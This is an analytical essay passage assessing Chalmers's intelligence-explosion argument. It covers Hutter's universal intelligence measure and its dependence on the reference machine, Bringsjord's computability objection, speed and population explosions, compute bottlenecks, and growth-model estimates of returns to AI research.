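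The table also assumes that zero on the scale means no intelligence, which isn't true of Υ. Leike and Hutter note that the lowest-scoring agent is one that seeks the least possible reward, and that scoring very low is as hard as scoring very high. An agent has to understand its environment well to fail that badly. They consider it natural to set up the measure so that a random agent scores 0.5. If we take ratios of scores literally, no machine can then be even twice as intelligent as a random one, which is absurd. It would make more sense to measure intelligence from the random agent's score. A person who scored 0.51 would then be 0.01 above the baseline, and a machine could be nearly 50 times as far above it.

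AI++ may also be closer than the 100-fold figure suggests. Suppose a mouse scores 0.05 and the most intelligent human scores 0.1. A machine as far beyond the human as the human is beyond the mouse would score 0.15 if the gap is measured as a difference and 0.2 if it is measured as a ratio, both well within the limit. If the mouse scores 0.01 instead, the difference gives 0.19, but the ratio gives 1, which no agent can reach. Nobody has measured the Υ of a mouse or a human, so the existence of a maximum does not settle whether AI++ is possible.

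### The choice of reference machine

Where people fall on the scale may depend on an arbitrary choice. The weight of an environment depends on K, the length of its shortest program, and K depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in command for chess, chess is a very simple environment. Theorists choose the language by picking a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program.

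For many purposes, the choice of machine hardly matters. Each machine can run programs written for any other by using a translator of fixed length, so changing the machine changes K by at most a constant. If the task is to predict a computable sequence, the change adds at most a fixed number of errors. Theorists call such results invariance theorems.

Leike and Hutter show that AIXI has no such protection. They construct a reference machine that gives a very large weight to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows some fixed policy, such as doing nothing, but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first deviation. An AIXI that uses this machine initially assigns a high probability to this threat. It would lose all future reward by testing the threat if the threat were real, and following the policy never produces any evidence against it. So AIXI keeps to the policy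 as long as it expects more than some tiny reward from doing so.

If the policy is terrible, this AIXI scores almost as low as any agent can on the original measure. Leike and Hutter get the same result by changing the measure instead of AIXI, since for any AIXI there is a reference machine on which it scores almost 0 while other agents score almost 1. For any computable policy, including doing nothing, there is also a reference machine on which that policy scores almost as high as possible. Hutter had called universal intelligence objective and unbiased in 2012, but in 2015 he and Leike called it "entirely subjective".

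This is a bigger problem than rescaling, because a new reference machine can change the order of the agents as well as the distances between them. There is still an upper limit, since the highest score is below 1 on every reference machine, but quite different agents may be close to it. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, 99.9% of the weight falls on an environment where the agent's first action leads to either heaven or hell, so every agent scores above 0.999 or below 0.001. If people were in the lower group, a machine that differed from them only in its first move would be about a thousand times as intelligent, and no later machine could improve on it by more than about 0.1%. Such a scale is no use for testing whether smarter designers build smarter machines.

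Nobody would choose that reference machine, and Leike and Hutter agree that it is unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory way to identify the natural ones. They report that Markus Müller tried in 2010 to weight all machines by how easily they simulate one another, and that the stable weights he was looking for do not exist. Accepting only machines with short translators to and from some standard machine just moves the choice to the standard machine, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) also notes. This restriction might not exclude the threatening machine either. If AIXI abandons the policy only when it expects less than a thousandth of the maximum reward, the threatening machine needs just ten extra bits to run the standard machine's programs. The translator in the other direction can also be fairly short if the policy is as simple as doing nothing.

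Even if everyone agreed on a reference machine, Υ would average over all computable environments, and people live in only one. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that some agents certainly do better than AIXI on Earth because they start with a lot of knowledge about it. Nobody would want AIXI to drive their car, although Google's driving system would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving. A machine could therefore be far better than people at science, business and machine design in this world without having a remarkably high Υ. The maximum of Υ limits average performance across all environments, and any limit on performance in ours may be quite different.

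*Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) explains that the formula also works with a smaller set of environments. A smaller set might bring the measure closer to what people care about, but someone would have to choose the environments, and believers in an intelligence explosion might choose differently from sceptics.

### How much room there is above humans

Without an agreed measure of intelligence, arguments about how close people are to the upper limit have to be informal. Hutter takes the possibility that we are close to it more seriously than Chalmers does. He observes that behaviour that seemed irrational has often turned out to be rational once people identified the right goal, so we may already be nearly optimal at achieving our goals. Machines with enormous computing power would then be more intelligent than us, but not incomprehensibly so. Hutter writes, "I doubt this, but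 cannot rule it out either".

The observation about rationality is weak evidence, though, because almost any agent looks close to fully rational if we choose its goals after seeing its behaviour. Someone who lies in bed all day is behaving optimally if the goal is to stay in bed. Leike and Hutter's theorem about doing nothing is an extreme version of the same point.

Hutter's reasons for doubt are that humans are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs more intelligent than worms, and that the difference is not just speed. He knows of no good argument that humans should be close to the top of the biological scale, let alone a scale that includes software. He extrapolates that much more intelligent machines or enhanced people are plausible. But comparing animals doesn't show where the scale ends, since the same extrapolation would have been right if made by the most intelligent dinosaur and wrong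 if made by the most intelligent possible being.

Chalmers reports a better argument from a sceptic. In *Response to ‘The Singularity’ by David Chalmers* (2012), McDermott remarked that it would be surprising if the minimum intelligence needed for civilisation were also the maximum possible. People presumably developed civilisation soon, in evolutionary terms, after becoming intelligent enough, so they are probably still close to the minimum. Chalmers adds that he would also be surprised if the minimum were anywhere near the maximum.

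This argument only needs levels of intelligence to be ordered, so it works even though nobody can put numbers on them. Its weak point is the word "near", because two different levels can still be close together, and we can't judge how surprising that would be without some idea of how widely possible levels of intelligence are spread. McDermott doubted that AI++ is possible, so he evidently didn't think his remark left room for a gap as large as the one between people and mice.

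Chalmers also argues that the space of possible systems is so large that evolution, an unplanned process, is very unlikely to have come near its limits. He later made the same point in Edge's *Is Superintelligence Impossible?*, saying that the roughly hundred billion human minds that have existed are "just the tiniest corner" of the space of possible minds.

The space of possible minds could be vast and still contain nothing much more intelligent than people. Tic-tac-toe has an enormous number of possible strategies, but almost all of them are bad, and the best are no better than one a child can learn in an afternoon. Evolution has explored only a tiny part of the space of minds, so it has missed a great many systems, but this doesn't show that any of them are far more intelligent than people.

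Chalmers's case is stronger if we consider what evolution was selecting for. Hutter says that higher intelligence used to help individuals survive and have more offspring, but that among people today it correlates positively with power and wealth and negatively with the number of children. Natural selection increases intelligence only as long as more intelligent individuals leave more descendants, whether or not a more intelligent brain is possible. Brains also have to use little energy and grow from an embryo, restrictions that don't apply to a computer the size of a warehouse. If human intelligence stopped where it did for reasons like these, we can infer little about the maximum from its level.

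This makes it likely that systems more intelligent than people are possible, and the extension premise requires no more room above human intelligence than that. AI++ requires much more, and Chalmers's arguments do not establish how much there is. He admits that he has no knockdown argument that AI++ is possible. Returns could also diminish even if there is plenty of room.

### Bringsjord's limit on what machines can create

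Bringsjord's objection in the symposium concerns a different kind of limit that doesn't depend on a numerical scale. He sorts machines by what they can compute, however long it takes. As Chalmers presents the argument, class M2 contains Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of an ordinary computer with unlimited memory. A higher class, M3, contains hypothetical machines that could compute more. The usual example of a task beyond M2 is the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop. Turing proved that no Turing machine can do this for every program.

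Bringsjord's main argument is that a machine in M2 can never create one in M3. If we start with ordinary AI, we can therefore never get to AI++, and at least one of Chalmers's premises must be false. His secondary argument is that humans are in M3 while AI can only be in M2, so AI will never reach even the human level.

The more important of Chalmers's two replies to the main argument is that intelligence varies enormously within a single class. If humans are in M2, the class runs from mice to Einstein. Bringsjord gives no reason to think any human is close to the top of M2, so it may have plenty of room for both AI+ and AI++. The main argument works only if AI++ has to be in M3, and that follows only if we identify intelligence with computational class. Chalmers says this definition is so far from the ordinary meaning of "intelligence" that the argument has no bearing on his own.

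His other reply is that an M2 machine might be able to create an M3 machine if physics allows M3 machines to exist. The theory of computation restricts only what a machine can do with its internal resources and with digital inputs and outputs. A computer that controlled a laboratory could send ordinary commands to its equipment to assemble a device that exploits some non-computable process in nature, without having to compute what the device computes.

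Chalmers responds to the secondary argument by saying there is little reason to think humans are in M3. Bringsjord doesn't argue for this claim in his commentary, but elsewhere he has relied on Gödel's theorem, which says that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic leaves some arithmetical statements undecided. Some philosophers conclude from the theorem that people can see truths that no machine can prove, but Chalmers thinks such arguments fail.

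Finally, Chalmers argues that even if humans were in M3, AI would not have to stay in M2. Humans are presumably natural systems, so nature would then contain non-computable processes that make human intelligence possible, and engineers might use the same processes in an artificial system. Bringsjord assumes without argument that people have only M2 resources for creating AI. The physicist Roger Penrose believes that the brain relies on non-algorithmic quantum processes, but Chalmers had already pointed out in 2010 that this would give no reason to think people could not build machines that use them.

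These last two replies leave Bringsjord few ways to defend his argument. If humans are in M2, their computational class doesn't prevent machines from matching them. If humans are in M3, he has to explain why only brains can use the processes that put them there. Hutter assumes that everything in nature is computable, which would put humans in M2 and make M3 machines physically impossible. On that assumption, AI isn't at a disadvantage because it can't create M3 machines, since nobody else could create or be one either.

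Universal intelligence illustrates Chalmers's point about variation within a class. AIXI is incomputable, so the most intelligent agent on that measure is outside M2, and no ordinary computer can equal it. But Leike and Hutter prove that computable agents can come as close as we like to any score that an agent can achieve, including AIXI's. Their proof uses a program that has stored what AIXI would do in every situation it could meet during the first k steps. If k is large enough, later rewards count for so little that the program's actions after step k barely affect its score. Leaving M2 would therefore not raise the upper limit on scores, which computable agents can approach but not reach.

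That program exists in the mathematical sense, but nobody could build it. If the agent can receive any of ten perceptions at each step, the program needs about 10^100 entries to cover 100 steps, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Ordinary computers would run out of memory and time long before they reached the limits of their computational class.

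## Speed and numbers as substitutes for intelligence

When no better algorithms can be found, someone can still run the existing ones on faster computers or run more copies of them. Chalmers falls back on this point in answering McDermott's doubts about AI++. He says that even near the limits of algorithms, a speed explosion (a rapid rise in computing speed) and a population explosion (a rapid rise in the number of artificial researchers) might be enough to produce a system very close to AI++.

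### The Manhattan Project in one second

Chalmers imagines a being that achieves in one second as much as the Manhattan Project achieved with hundreds of geniuses in five years. He thinks such a being would be at least as far beyond us as we are beyond a dog, if not a mouse. The gap would be wider still if McDermott's hundreds of AI+ systems took the place of the geniuses.

Five years is about 158 million seconds, so a team of machines that matched the original scientists one for one would have to work about 158 million times as fast to do five years of work in one second. A single machine doing the work of 300 people would have to be about 47 billion times as fast as one of them.

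If computing speed doubled every two years, a 160-million-fold increase would take about 54 years. The argument for a speed explosion, which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff set out in 1985, is that such an increase could come much sooner. Suppose that designing a processor twice as fast takes two years of work, and that human-level machines take over the job. The first doubling takes them two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. The doublings continue until they reach physical limits, and together they take less than four years.

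Chalmers notes that a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion are logically independent but work well together. If each generation were 10% more intelligent as well as twice as fast, the 49 generations needed for a 100-fold gain in intelligence would take place within those four years. The doubling of speed would explain the short timescale, but the 10% gains in intelligence would still depend on the proportionality thesis.

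The fallback does not assume the 10% gains, and it does not require any machine to design a more intelligent successor. By Chalmers's own rule that speed alone is not intelligence, the being in his example may be no more intelligent than the people at Los Alamos. He claims only that something "quite close to a singularity" would follow. For many purposes that is close enough, since an enemy of ordinary intelligence would still be dangerous if it could finish a weapons programme every second.

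The comparison with dogs is harder to defend. People don't think faster than dogs, and a dog that thought 160 million times as fast would still not design a bomb. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter adds that if people were close to an upper limit on intelligence, they could record a sped-up virtual world, play it back in slow motion and understand it. He thinks people are unlikely to be that close to a limit, but Chalmers needs the fallback for roughly that case. Historians could study the one-second project for years and follow every step, while a dog could not follow the original project at any speed.

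### Faster agents and faster environments

Hutter argues that if extra computing power speeds up the software agents in a virtual world and their surroundings equally, the agents will notice nothing unless they can observe the outside world, which would seem to slow down. Chalmers replies that some processes would probably not speed up, so the agents would have something to compare their own speed with.

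Speeding up only the environment has the same effect as slowing down the agent. The agent gets more information for each action it takes, much as an office worker would get more done if slow colleagues answered immediately. The agent's decisions should improve as long as it has enough computing power to process what it receives, but it can use only so much information.

The relevant case for the Manhattan Project example is the one in which only the agent speeds up. The agent has more time to think about each observation, which should lead to better decisions, but it waits longer, by its own clock, for new information. To a machine that thinks 160 million times as fast as a person, one second feels like five years, and the result of a one-day experiment takes more than 400,000 years to arrive. A mathematician might use that time well, but a chemist would run out of things to learn from the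 old data long before the new data came in. Hutter suspects that there is a limit to what any agent can do with a fixed amount of information, though he is less sure of this limit than of the one on processing it.

Hutter also doubts that more agents necessarily means more intelligence. If the extra computing power goes into more agents, each agent has no more than before, so its intelligence stays bounded even if its algorithms improve. A larger society may produce more inventions per year, and an ant colony does seem more intelligent than an ant, but it is not obvious that intelligence keeps increasing as the colony grows. He sees no clear positive correlation between the number of individuals who take part in a decision and the intelligence of the outcome.

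Research teams, unlike committees, mostly divide the work. A thousand researchers can test a thousand ideas and keep the best, even if they would struggle to agree as a group. But a thousand copies of one program are likely to have similar ideas and the same blind spots, so they may explore less than a thousand different people would.

Hutter's strongest claim is that an intelligence explosion "seems implausible" in a virtual world whose computing power never grows, even with better algorithms. He gives little argument for this, and later progress in software offers some reason to doubt it. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that between 2019 and 2026 better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700. But researchers' computing power was also growing quickly in those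 years, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that some gains credited to software may have come from that growth or been possible only because of it. Matching an old model with less training time is also easier than building a much more intelligent one with the same computers.

### Where speed ends and intelligence begins

Many AI programs give better answers the longer they run. A chess program on a faster processor can look further ahead in the time it has, so it plays better moves with the same code. It is hard to say whether the program has become more intelligent or only faster. Hutter raises the same difficulty about software, asking whether a program is more intelligent than another that always gives the same answers but takes longer. He concludes that the boundary between speed and intelligence is not easy to draw.

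Chalmers agrees that distinguishing improvements in speed from improvements in algorithms isn't easy, but thinks we can do it "reasonably well". We can then stipulate which kind counts as an increase in "intelligence". This works for the chess program, since an engineer can check whether the code or the processor changed.

However, the same stipulation has to apply throughout the argument. If speed counts as intelligence, the proportionality thesis is easier to believe, because a faster designer can give its successor a faster processor, but AI++ may then be nothing more than people thinking very quickly. If speed doesn't count, AI++ is a more remarkable prospect, but the Manhattan Project is no longer an example of it. Chalmers's definition of intelligence as behaviour doesn't settle whether speed counts, because a student who thinks twice as fast does better in an exam only if it has a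 time limit.

### The work that stays slow

A fast mind can finish a project quickly only if the rest of the work is also fast. Suppose a tenth of the work cannot go any faster. If the other nine-tenths goes 10 times as fast, the whole project goes 5.3 times as fast. If it goes 100 times as fast, the whole project goes 9.2 times as fast. The whole project can never go more than 10 times as fast, so one that used to take five years would still take at least six months.

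A being that thinks very fast could finish the Manhattan Project in one second only if no step took longer than a second. The real project required huge plants to produce uranium and plutonium, and thinking faster does not make concrete set faster. A cleverer designer might avoid some of the slow steps, but that would require more intelligence rather than faster thinking.

The speed explosion has the same problem, because a factory has to make each new processor. Suppose manufacturing takes a tenth of the original two years, about ten weeks, and never speeds up. Then 27 doublings take about nine years instead of four. Every doubling takes at least ten weeks, so speed no longer becomes infinite in a finite time. But the later doublings take little longer than that, so speed still grows far more quickly than it ever has. A slow step can therefore invalidate the one-second example but leave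 much of the speed explosion intact.

### Experiments in AI research

The slow part of AI research is largely experiments. Researchers test ideas by training models, which takes computing power, and hiring more researchers does not provide more of it. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, calls this bottleneck one of the strongest objections to an intelligence explosion driven by software alone.

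How much a shortage of computing power slows research depends on whether researchers can make up for missing experiments. They might manage by choosing experiments more carefully or running smaller ones, or every good idea might eventually need a large test. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, labour and computing power are substitutes, and adding researchers alone can raise research effort without limit. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed amount of computing power limits research effort however many researchers are added. If σ is 0, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra computing power.

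In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ from what AI companies bought. When wages rise relative to the price of computing, a company that can easily replace staff with computing will shift heavily towards computing. Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of staff, wages, computing power and its price for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

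Their baseline estimate of σ is 2.58, which makes researchers and computing power strong substitutes. But when they assume that researchers need a certain number of experiments close to the size of the largest current models, the estimate falls to −0.10. The theory does not allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. A σ of 0 would mean that extra researchers are useless without more large experiments.

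Both versions describe the same behaviour by the companies but use different prices. One uses the price of raw computing power, which became much cheaper relative to wages. The companies moved their spending towards it, as they would if it could replace staff. The other uses the price of a near-frontier experiment, which rose faster than wages because the models grew so quickly. Spending still moved towards experiments, as it would if the companies couldn't do without them.

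How much a population explosion could achieve depends heavily on the choice of σ. The table shows the factor by which research effort would rise if the number of researchers grew while computing power stayed fixed. It uses Whitfill and Wu's formula and gives labour and computing power equal weight for illustration.

| Researchers multiplied by | σ = 2.58 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
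| 10 | 4.6 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 330 | 32 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 million | About 320,000 | 1,000 | 24 | 1 |
| Unlimited | No limit | No limit | 32 | 1 |

A σ of 0.83 corresponds to an example in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, where an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers speeds up software progress only about 30-fold. A small drop in σ, from 1 to 0.83, introduces this ceiling. By the same formula, unlimited computing power with a fixed staff would bring at most a 32-fold gain, so anyone who accepts a ceiling on the gain from adding researchers must also accept one on the gain from adding computing power.

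Equal weights may overstate the researchers' contribution. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill use AI companies' spending to estimate that computing power has a weight of about two-thirds. With σ at 1, a thousandfold increase in researchers would then raise research effort only tenfold.

Whitfill and Wu think an explosion is possible if σ is above 1, depending on the overall returns to research. If σ is below 1, an explosion would require each discovery to make later ones so much easier that even a fixed human staff could set one off, which they consider fairly implausible.

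They do not know which version is right. The baseline has better data, but if it were correct, allowing for the size of the largest models should not have changed the estimate, and it did. The baseline is also less stable than they suggest. Its σ falls to 1.49 when they use only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculate the price of computing differently, although they say that all their checks gave qualitatively similar results. The second figure is below the crucial value of 1, though not clearly different from it.

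The version with large experiments relies on a very rough assumption. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company's research computing was always a third of its training computing, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run never changed, and they admit that the estimate could be badly wrong if it did. Cunningham and colleagues cite a different estimate for OpenAI in the same year, in which experiments took 90% of the computing power for research and development and final training runs took 10%. That makes the ratio nine instead of a third, although the two estimates may define research and training differently. Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote this later paper, which calls their earlier findings on substitution "inconclusive".

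There is some independent reason to think large experiments matter. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured progress in software may come from a few innovations that help more as training runs get larger. Researchers who could run only small experiments might overlook or underestimate such an innovation.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) calculates that if the growth of computing power halved, the growth of AI time horizons (the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete) would also halve. If algorithmic progress also depends on human researchers, the reduction would be about 45%. The calculation assumes that research needs computing power, so it estimates the effect of a computing bottleneck but doesn't test whether one exists.

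A bottleneck of this kind need not last, because companies can buy more computers. Cunningham and colleagues point out that revenue from better AI already pays for more computing power. They expect feedback loops through the wider economy to be slower than the loop through software, since people have to build the chips and data centres. This delay would weaken the case for AI++ "soon after" AI+ more than the case for AI++ itself.

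### More researchers or better ones

Nearly all these estimates measure AI researchers by their number. Whitfill and Wu assume an AI that can replace a human researcher, and calculate how many copies a company could run as its algorithms improve. Ho and Whitfill observe in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that most models of an intelligence explosion increase the number of AI systems, not their intelligence, and that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would arguably have little effect on the world. Nobody knows whether a researcher who is twice as intelligent is worth two ordinary ones or a thousand. The estimates of σ therefore bear more directly on Chalmers's fallback than on the proportionality thesis.

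More intelligent researchers might also need fewer experiments, because they would predict more of the results. *TasteVal* (2026) offers a little evidence that thinking can substitute for computing power. It tested Anthropic's model Opus 5.0 on research tasks with different amounts of reasoning, and the model's compute efficiency rose as it reasoned more. Moving from the highest ordinary setting to a more intensive one made the model 1.38 times as efficient, but raised total cost by 53%. The 95% confidence interval for that efficiency ratio runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so this last step may not have improved efficiency at all.

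Ho and Whitfill propose a more direct test: give researchers randomly assigned computing budgets and see how much each group discovers. They want to know, too, how often an algorithm that works in small training runs also works in large ones. Testing this at the largest scale requires enough computing power for a frontier training run, so very few organisations could do it.

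## Measured returns to research effort

Until someone runs such an experiment, estimates of the return to AI research must come mainly from past records of effort and progress. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky called for such work in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a year after Chalmers complained that his commentators had neglected the proportionality thesis. Yudkowsky wrote about returns on cognitive reinvestment, or how much more intelligence a system gains by using the intelligence it has to design better algorithms or faster computers. He wanted each side to write down a curve for these returns, so that evidence from human evolution, computer chess and elsewhere could rule some curves out. Economists already had a suitable family of curves for technology in general.

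### The growth model

The usual version comes from the economist Charles Jones (1995). If A is the level of a technology and L is the amount of research labour, then

growth rate of A = c × L^λ × A^(−β),

where c is a constant. For AI, Cunningham and colleagues take A to be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when researchers find a way to reach the same capabilities with half the training computation.

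The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If it is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, the gain is smaller because they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder progress becomes as the level of technology, A, rises. If it is 1, the percentage growth that a fixed staff can achieve halves each time A doubles.

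The ratio r = λ/β combines the two. If research labour keeps doubling at a steady pace, A eventually grows r times as fast, so when r is 2, A doubles twice each time labour doubles.

If AI systems do the research, doubling the efficiency of algorithms lets a company run roughly twice as many AI researchers on the same computers, so L rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). As A rises, the growth rate increases if r is above 1, stays constant if r is 1, and falls if r is below 1. The table is based on the assumptions that λ is 1 and the first doubling takes a year.

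| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Twice as long | 1,023 years |
| 0.8 | 19% longer | About 25 years |
| 1 | The same | 10 years |
| 1.25 | 13% shorter | About 5.8 years |
| 2 | 29% shorter | About 3.3 years |

If r is 2, the model implies infinitely many doublings within about 3.4 years, so something outside the model has to stop them. If r is 0.5, the doublings also continue forever, but each takes twice as long as the last.

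### How r differs from the design exponent

A design exponent below 1 limits how capable a chain of machines can become, because the exponent relates each designer to the best system it can ever build. An r below 1 sets no such limit. The growth model has no best system, because even a fixed staff keeps making progress, though ever more slowly.

With an r of 0.5 in the table above, A rises by the same amount every year. If a generation of machines lasts a year, successive gains are 100%, 50%, 33% and so on, which satisfies only the difference reading of the thesis. But if a generation lasts as long as it takes to improve A by 10%, every generation gains 10% by definition, whatever r is. So r matters less to the thesis itself than to the words "soon after" in the amplification premise, because with a low r the thesis could still be true and AI++ could be centuries away.

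The growth model also has no variable for the researchers' intelligence. In its simplest form, better algorithms bring more AI researchers, each no more intelligent than before. So r could be above 1 even if no machine ever designed one more intelligent than itself, as long as the copies kept finding ways to run more copies. Chalmers's thesis is about increases in intelligence, so an estimate of r is at best indirect evidence for it.

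### Thorstad on research productivity

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. The easy fish are caught first, and the rest are harder to catch. He cites evidence of declining returns in several fields. The number of new drugs that US regulators approved per billion dollars of research, after inflation, fell from over 40 in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Rich countries increased agricultural research spending by more than 60% between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

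His example closest to AI is Moore's law, the doubling of hardware capacity every two years. The productivity of semiconductor research fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, and the industry kept doubling capacity only by using vastly more labour and capital.

If progress stayed steady while productivity fell 18-fold, research effort must have risen about 18-fold, a little over four doublings. Hardware capacity doubled about 21 times over the same 43 years. That makes r about 5, far above the level at which growth would accelerate if the technology supplied its own researchers. Chip progress did not accelerate because more transistors did not automatically mean more chip designers. Research productivity can fall for decades in a field with a very high r, so we cannot tell from the fall alone whether self-improvement would stall.

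Thorstad argues that even a small decline in research productivity would become very large when compounded over many cycles of self-improvement. This is true, but research effort compounds too. If λ is 1, an r of 5 corresponds to a β of 0.2. A 1,000-fold improvement then cuts research productivity to a quarter of its original level, while the number of AI researchers rises 1,000-fold. The decline outweighs the growth in effort only if β is greater than λ, or if something else, such as a shortage of computing power, stops effort from keeping up.

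His better argument is based on what happened next. Transistors are now only about ten times the diameter of an atom, and he notes that most forecasters expect Moore's law to end this decade or think it already has. Nobody could have predicted this from the value of r over the preceding 43 years. An estimate of r measures the returns to research already done, but an intelligence explosion would depend on the returns to later research.

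Thorstad also considers whether machines might be better at finding new ideas. He grants that research productivity falls partly because a growing body of knowledge is hard to master, and that machines would cope with this better than people do. But he thinks the rest of the decline occurs because the easily found ideas are running out. The growth model is consistent with this view, since β applies to whoever does the research.

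### Hardware and performance

Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the hardware behind it. He relies on a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues (2022), which covers chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. In each field, people applied exponentially more computing power over time, but performance improved only linearly. If intelligence grew in proportion to hardware, he points out, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022, because the number of transistors in the best circuits rose by that factor.

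Performance in chess and Go grows "linearly" when measured on the Elo scale, which is logarithmic. If each doubling of computing power adds 50 Elo points, a program's rating rises in a straight line, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, improving by a third with each doubling. After ten doublings, the program has about 1,000 times the computing power and about 18 times the odds, which is still far from proportionate. For the odds to grow in proportion to computing power, each doubling would have to add about 120 points.

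Weather prediction may be different. If errors in a forecast double every two days, halving the initial error makes the forecast useful for two more days, and halving it again adds only another two. The linear scale matters here because a farmer deciding when to harvest cares about days, not because it makes progress look slow.

Thorstad invites his opponents to supply a plausible measure on which performance grows exponentially. AI time horizons, which researchers began to publish after his paper came out, are a fair candidate because they have grown exponentially and are measured in hours of work, a unit people understand. But a system that can do a two-hour task isn't obviously twice as intelligent as one that can only do a one-hour task.

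The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts models' results on many benchmarks onto one scale, and it can support opposite conclusions depending on how we read it. Cunningham and colleagues use Epoch AI's data to estimate that doubling a model's training computation adds about 4.5 points. If we read the points directly as capability, this matches Thorstad's pattern, in which exponential inputs bring linear gains. For mathematical convenience, however, Cunningham and colleagues define capability as e (about 2.718) to the power of the ECI score, so the same doubling multiplies capability by about 90.

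The hardware evidence cannot settle whether gains in intelligence are proportionate, because it relies on a measure that can be rescaled. Thorstad is also answering people who extrapolate from faster processors to greater intelligence, whereas Chalmers's proportionality thesis is about what a more intelligent designer can build. If designers could improve their successors only by adding hardware, Thorstad's pattern would be a serious problem for the thesis, because each equal step would require a multiple of the hardware needed for the last. It is less of a problem if they find better algorithms.

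### Kirk-Giannini and Davidson's reply

Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson answered recent philosophical critics of the singularity hypothesis in a draft paper, *Rebooting the Singularity* (2025). They distinguish a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one and argue that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. If they are right, Thorstad's case against sustained hyperbolic growth matters less, but Chalmers's argument still needs enough growth to get from AI+ to AI++.

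Kirk-Giannini and Davidson defend the strong version with a growth model and with estimates of r for various kinds of software from Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho's *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). Their draft put r at 1.51 for linear programming, a mathematical technique for finding the best plan under a set of constraints. That figure seems to come from a simple calculation, which Kirk-Giannini prefers because it depends less on the choice of statistical model. The study's more elaborate model gives a central estimate of about 1.08, which is also above 1, but only barely.

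The difference matters because the threshold of 1 assumes that AI research labour doubles whenever A doubles. If useful labour rises only 1.87-fold, because additional copies are worth slightly less than the first ones, r has to exceed 1.11 for progress to accelerate. An r of 1.51 is still high enough, but 1.08 is not. Kirk-Giannini thinks strict proportion is about right because every copy of an excellent researcher is excellent, whereas a company that keeps hiring engineers has to settle for weaker ones as the talent runs out. His critics reply that copies share the same blind spots, but neither side has measured how much useful labour additional copies contribute.

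Thorstad objects that the Turing example samples only one moment in the history of computing. His objection also applies to these estimates, though less strongly, because they cover years of research. But people did all of that research, and r would have to stay above the threshold while capabilities rose far beyond anything in the data.

### Estimates of r for AI

For AI itself, Cunningham and colleagues estimate r by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. This method works only if progress has been fairly steady. They collect several published estimates of algorithmic progress, which differ greatly, and assume that research effort has tripled each year, since staff at the leading companies and the supply of chips have both grown at roughly that rate. Staff may have grown more slowly, so the table also gives r if effort only doubled each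 year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | r if effort triples each year | r if effort doubles each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (training at small scale) | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| 2.5-fold (training at the largest scale) | 0.83 | 1.3 |
| 3-fold (initial training of language models) | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 3.5-fold (all improvements) | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 10-fold (all improvements) | 2.1 | 3.3 |

Cunningham and colleagues use the threefold figure, which gives an r of exactly 1, the dividing line. On the same assumption about effort, the other published figures give values of r from 0.37 to 2.1.

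The gap between small and large scales fits Epoch AI's suggestion that some innovations help more in larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals T, the amount of training computation, multiplied by the smaller of A and T. If both are 10, capability is 100, and raising A to 1,000 changes nothing until T rises too. Under this formula, automated researchers with a fixed set of computers would soon run out of useful discoveries, even if r had looked high while computing power was growing.

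Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a more hopeful reading. Researchers may have looked for algorithms that work at large scale because they expected their computers to keep improving. With fixed computing power, they would have had a reason to look for other kinds of algorithms, much as university laboratories do now. The historical data cannot show which reading is right, because computing power grew throughout the period.

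### Whether the feedback sustains itself

Even an accurate r would not be enough, because people still do much of the research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask whether the acceleration of AI progress has become self-sustaining, meaning that it would continue without any growth in human labour or computing power. They multiply r by the effect of better algorithms on capabilities and by the effect of greater capabilities on research effort. The acceleration is self-sustaining if the product is greater than 1. Changing the scale used to measure capabilities does not change the product, because it raises one of the last two numbers and lowers the other by the same factor.

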